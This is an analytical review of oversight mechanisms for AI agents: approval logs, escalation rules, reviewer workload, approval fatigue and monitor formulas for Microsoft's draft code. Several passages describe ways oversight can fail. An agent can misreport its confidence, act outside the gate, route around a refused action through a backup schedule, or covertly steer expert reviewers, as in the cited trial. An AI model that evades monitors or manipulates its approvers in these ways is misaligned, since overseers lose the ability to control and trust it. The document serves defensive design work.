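*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a four-step cycle for every irreversible call: request, decide, execute and audit. (A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do.) The software logs the request and asks a "broker" to approve or deny it. It then runs the call if approved, and links all the records under one request number. The broker can be a person, a written policy, a remote service, or a rule that denies everything. If a human broker doesn't answer in time,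 the software denies the request by default.

An approval in this log can come from software instead of a person. Once a trusted signer has examined a skill, the software automatically approves the irreversible calls on that skill's list. The log records the broker's name, so a rule that requires human approval has to check that name as well as the answer.

Metere's correctness test compares the log with the changes made to a set of files. Each change must match a record of an executed call with the same operation and target, and each such record must match a change. Metere argues in a short proof sketch that a match rules out four faults: an action that bypassed the gate, a forged record, a silent failure and an action on the wrong target. In 27,000 simulated runs, the test caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. In a second experiment, language models wrote attacks on two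 messaging channels, and the open-source version of the software caught 76.3% of the attacks. According to Metere, the attempts it missed contained no real fault.

The simulated runs provide no evidence about human approvers because the broker approved everything. Each run also contained at most one fault, but two faults can cancel each other out. If an approved change to a file silently fails while another program changes the same file outside the gate, the test passes because the log has one record and one change occurred. Metere lists a similar overlap among the test's limits.

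The test has two further gaps. As printed, it counts records of executed calls without looking up the decision, so a logged call that nobody approved would also match. It also doesn't check content, as Metere acknowledges, so an agent with approval to add one line to a file could add a different line and still pass. A monitor would have to check the four properties of a request separately.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) replaces "allow or deny" with six interventions: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back. "Escalate" suspends the agent and sends the decision to a person, an agent with more authority, or an external workflow. The suspended agent continues only when an answer arrives.

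A manager can answer an escalation with any of the six interventions, so they can return an altered call or reduce the agent's permissions instead of just refusing. They can also escalate again, and the definition doesn't rule out two managers sending a request back and forth forever.

The definition of "escalate" has no timeout, although "defer" has a deadline and "pause" can have one. An unanswered request therefore has the same effect as an indefinite pause, which is how Tallam represents a denial. Copying the timeout from "pause" would be a mistake, because a paused agent resumes when the time runs out. An escalating agent would then proceed with the call without an answer, unless a later check stopped it.

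Tallam argues for the architecture's main properties but says nobody has formally proved them. The reported tests cover the core of the policy engine, including its speed, the integrity of its records and its limits on delegated permissions. They don't include a live agent, so the escalation procedure remains a proposal.

### Triggers that software can check

Some escalation triggers, such as a payment above $500, any change to the payroll database, or any use of a tool that sends messages to customers, require checking only the tool call against a list.

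A tool call alone doesn't show whether its effect is irreversible, but Metere defines this escalation trigger exactly, by the route an action takes. A write counts as reversible if it goes through a buffer that can cancel it, and irreversible otherwise. This is cautious, since deleting a file that has a backup elsewhere still counts as irreversible. The classification also covers only the object being changed. If an agent changes a price, the software can restore it an hour later, but can't undo the orders customers placed in between.

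Other triggers depend on the agent's own judgement, such as "escalate whenever you are unsure". No outside monitor can enforce this rule from tool calls alone. Two versions of a model could receive the same request and write the same call, but one might give that call a probability of 99% while the other gives it 40% and nearly chooses a different customer's account. The rule requires only the second version to escalate, but the two traces are identical, so any monitor that sees only the calls must treat them alike and get one of them wrong.

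To enforce such a rule, a designer has to replace "unsure" with something the monitor can observe:

| Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| confidence that the agent reports | The agent writes the number itself, so a model that always reports 99% never triggers a review. |
| probability the model gave to the call | Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities. |
| agreement between repeated attempts at the same decision | A model that makes the same mistake every time agrees with itself. |

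A monitor can then guarantee that every call below a chosen threshold goes to a person, but it can't guarantee that every mistaken call does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls are mistaken, and the measure flags 80% of the mistaken calls and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers receive 16 mistaken calls and 98 sound ones, so only about one flagged call in seven is mistaken, and the other four mistaken calls go through without review.

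A designer can sometimes define an exact trigger for escalating a request whose intent is unclear. If a user asks the agent to refund "J. Smith" and the database returns two customers with that name, the software can count the matches and escalate. When no such trigger is available, engineers can still test a model with deliberately incomplete requests and measure how often it escalates, but the results don't guarantee what it will do on the next call.

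### Reviewer load

Exact triggers can still send people more requests than they can read. For example, a company's agents might make 20,000 tool calls a day, of which 1,000 are irreversible, 100 of them high-risk. A reviewer needs five minutes to judge a high-risk call and two minutes to judge any other, and can spend six hours a day reviewing.

| What goes to a person | Reviews per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
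|---|---|---|---|
| every call | 20,000 | 672 | 112 |
| every irreversible call | 1,000 | 38 | 7 |
| 100 high-risk calls, plus a random 5% of the other 900 irreversible calls | 145 | 10 | 2 |

If the company sends all 1,000 irreversible calls to one reviewer, that person can properly judge about 156 of them, at an average of 2.3 minutes each. The other 844 expire, and the timeout rule decides them. It blocks them if silence means refusal and lets them run unread if silence means consent. To get through all 1,000, the reviewer would have to spend less than 22 seconds on each call.

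AI companies already face this problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Waiting for people also slows agents down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how these companies delegate research to agents, quotes the same study as finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

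Pistillo and colleagues also report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 560 people working 30 hours a week. This review happens after the agent has acted, so it can't replace approval. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

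### Approval without consideration

A monitor can prove that someone clicked "approve", but not that they thought about the request. The trace is the same whether the reviewer spent 40 seconds reading the request or looking out of the window. A minimum reading time would stop instant clicks but couldn't show whether the reviewer had used that time to read.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they accumulate. Metere states that overloaded operators approve everything but doesn't measure this effect. Direct evidence about people who approve agents' actions is scarce. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well human reviewers at AI companies catch problems that monitors either send them or miss. They quote a company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

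In a trial described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), people chose the option that their agent covertly favoured 86% of the time. The 50 participants, all specialists in causal inference, worked with a coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four analytical decisions and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. Both options were defensible each time. For instance, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

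In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they had results, but only after 17 participants had started.

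| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| participants chose the agent's option in the four analytical decisions | 86%, against 50% by chance |
| effect of the agent's preference on those decisions | 72 percentage points |
| effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation | 17 percentage points (p = 0.069) |
| participants who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
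| participants who mentioned the agent in any justification | 15% |

The 72 points are the difference between the 86% who chose an option when the agent favoured it and the 14% who chose it when the agent favoured the other one.

Random assignment makes the trial strong evidence that agents influence experts. It is weaker evidence about approvals, because participants were working on an analysis alongside the agent, not reviewing finished proposals, and neither option was wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% when discussing how people authorise major decisions, but the closest equivalent in the trial is the final recommendation, where the measured effect was much smaller and could be due to chance.

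The earlier decisions may still have shaped the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common answer. If a company asks for human approval only at the end, it may therefore be too late for the person to influence the decisions that shaped the recommendation.

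Following the agent was often sensible. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. A reviewer who distrusted every suggestion would lose much of this benefit.

The trial casts doubt on the common safeguard of making approvers write a reason. Most participants gave reasons that came at least partly from the agent, and few said so. According to 凤凰网, the researchers suggest having the agent present the best case for both options, or asking for the person's view first. Asking first may not be enough by itself, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed.

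### Fewer reviews and planted mistakes

One response to fatigue is to reserve people's attention for the riskiest calls, as in the last row of the reviewer table. Metere similarly has people stop reviewing calls that a verified skill has declared. With fewer calls to review, people have time to check each one carefully, but 855 irreversible calls a day now run without a person seeing them. If 1% of the 900 lower-risk calls are harmful, there are nine harmful calls a day, and the random sample includes one about every other day. Sampling can reveal over several weeks that something is wrong, but it stops few individual mistakes.

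The software must also calculate the risk level from the call and its data. If the software relies on the agent's own description of a request as routine, the agent is deciding whether a person reviews the request.

Another reply is to test the reviewers with planted mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many deliberately flawed proposals people reject. They point out that US airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows.

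If two reviewers handle 145 requests a day, planting three mistakes a day would give 60 in 20 working days. If the reviewers caught 45, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. The company could then use a monitor to suspend approvals whenever the estimated rate fell below a set level. The company must also ensure that a planted request never runs, even if someone approves it: ∀i G (planted(i) → G ¬execute(i)).

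The measured rate is probably too high because people behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note. It also applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. A reviewer who reliably spots a wrong account number may still approve a well-written argument for a bad decision. Even so, the rate is the best available substitute for observing whether people think about what they approve, because it measures the result of their thinking.

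### When refusing or waiting does harm

An automated car can stop, and an F-16 about to hit the ground can level its wings and pull up. These fallbacks work in most situations because the danger is physical and known in advance. An LLM agent often has an equally simple fallback. If nobody approves an email, the software doesn't send it, and the customer waits.

Other tasks have no safe place to stop. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database. After 6,000, it finds records in an unexpected format and asks a person whether it may change them. Nobody answers overnight. New orders from the first 6,000 customers go into the new database, but the billing program still reads the old one, so the company fails to bill those orders even though every authority rule has held.

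The right result of a timeout therefore depends on the task:

| Situation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| An agent wants to send an offer to customers. | Refuse. |
| A database migration is half finished. | Undo the completed steps, or continue to a stopping point that a person approved in advance. |
| An agent suspects that a thief is emptying an account. | Freeze the account temporarily and keep trying to reach a person. |

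For the migration, Tallam proposes pairing each step with one that reverses it, an established technique called the saga pattern. If the agent has to stop, the software runs the reversing steps. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so Tallam requires explicit permission for them. Undoing one agent's work is difficult if other agents have since changed the same records.

An agent that waits a long time for an answer might also lose the authority to reverse its own steps, because Tallam's architecture removes a permission as soon as its time runs out. A designer should therefore make the permission to undo last longer than the permission to act.

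A model checker can find these problems before the agent starts. The designer models the task's steps and checks that, in every state where the agent may have to wait, the system can either stay there safely for the whole timeout or reach a stable state without a person's help. In the migration, the checker would report the state with 6,000 accounts moved as a counterexample. The simplest fix is to ask a person to approve the whole plan, including how to abandon it, before the agent moves the first account.

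Freezing the bank account is harder to justify, because the agent gains authority to act when the reviewer doesn't reply. An attacker who could delay the reviewer's messages could then make the agent freeze accounts at will. A designer should let the agent act without a reply only for a short list of reversible actions with a time limit. Refusing by default also has a risk, because it would let the money leave while the request was pending.

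### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the behaviour of its models. The 37-page draft is for models developed in 2027 and later, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sees it as a constitution of sorts for those models.

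*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes the main clauses of Microsoft's draft code. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Parts of these clauses could become formulas for a monitor. Here r is a resource, such as a file or an account, and W is the weak form of "until":

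| Clause | What a formula can require | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown. | After a stop command, only listed clean-up steps run, and the task ends within a deadline: G (stop → (G (execute → cleanup) ∧ F≤T ended)) | whether the model tries to talk a user out of giving the command |
| Fail rather than work around the rules. | After a refusal, the agent doesn't change that resource unless someone later approves it: ∀r G (refuse(r) → (¬change(r) W approve(r))) | whether a change to something else has the same forbidden effect |
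| Put human control above finishing the task. | No approval rule has an exception for unfinished work. | how the model weighs the two when no rule applies |

The shutdown clause is the easiest to enforce, because the surrounding software can stop running an agent's calls whether or not the model complies. The model's compliance matters for channels the software doesn't control. The formula allows clean-up steps because an immediate stop could leave the customer accounts split between two databases. The list of these steps should be short and fixed in advance, since an agent that could add to it could keep working after the stop command.

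Working around a rule is much harder to define. If a person refuses to let an agent delete a file, the formula also prevents the agent from overwriting it with blank text, since this changes the same resource. The formula doesn't prevent the agent from changing a backup schedule so that another program deletes the file that night. A designer could add the schedule to the protected resources, but would have to think of this route before the agent found it. The stricter alternative is to end the task after any refusal, as Anthropic's classifier system does when it flags an action.
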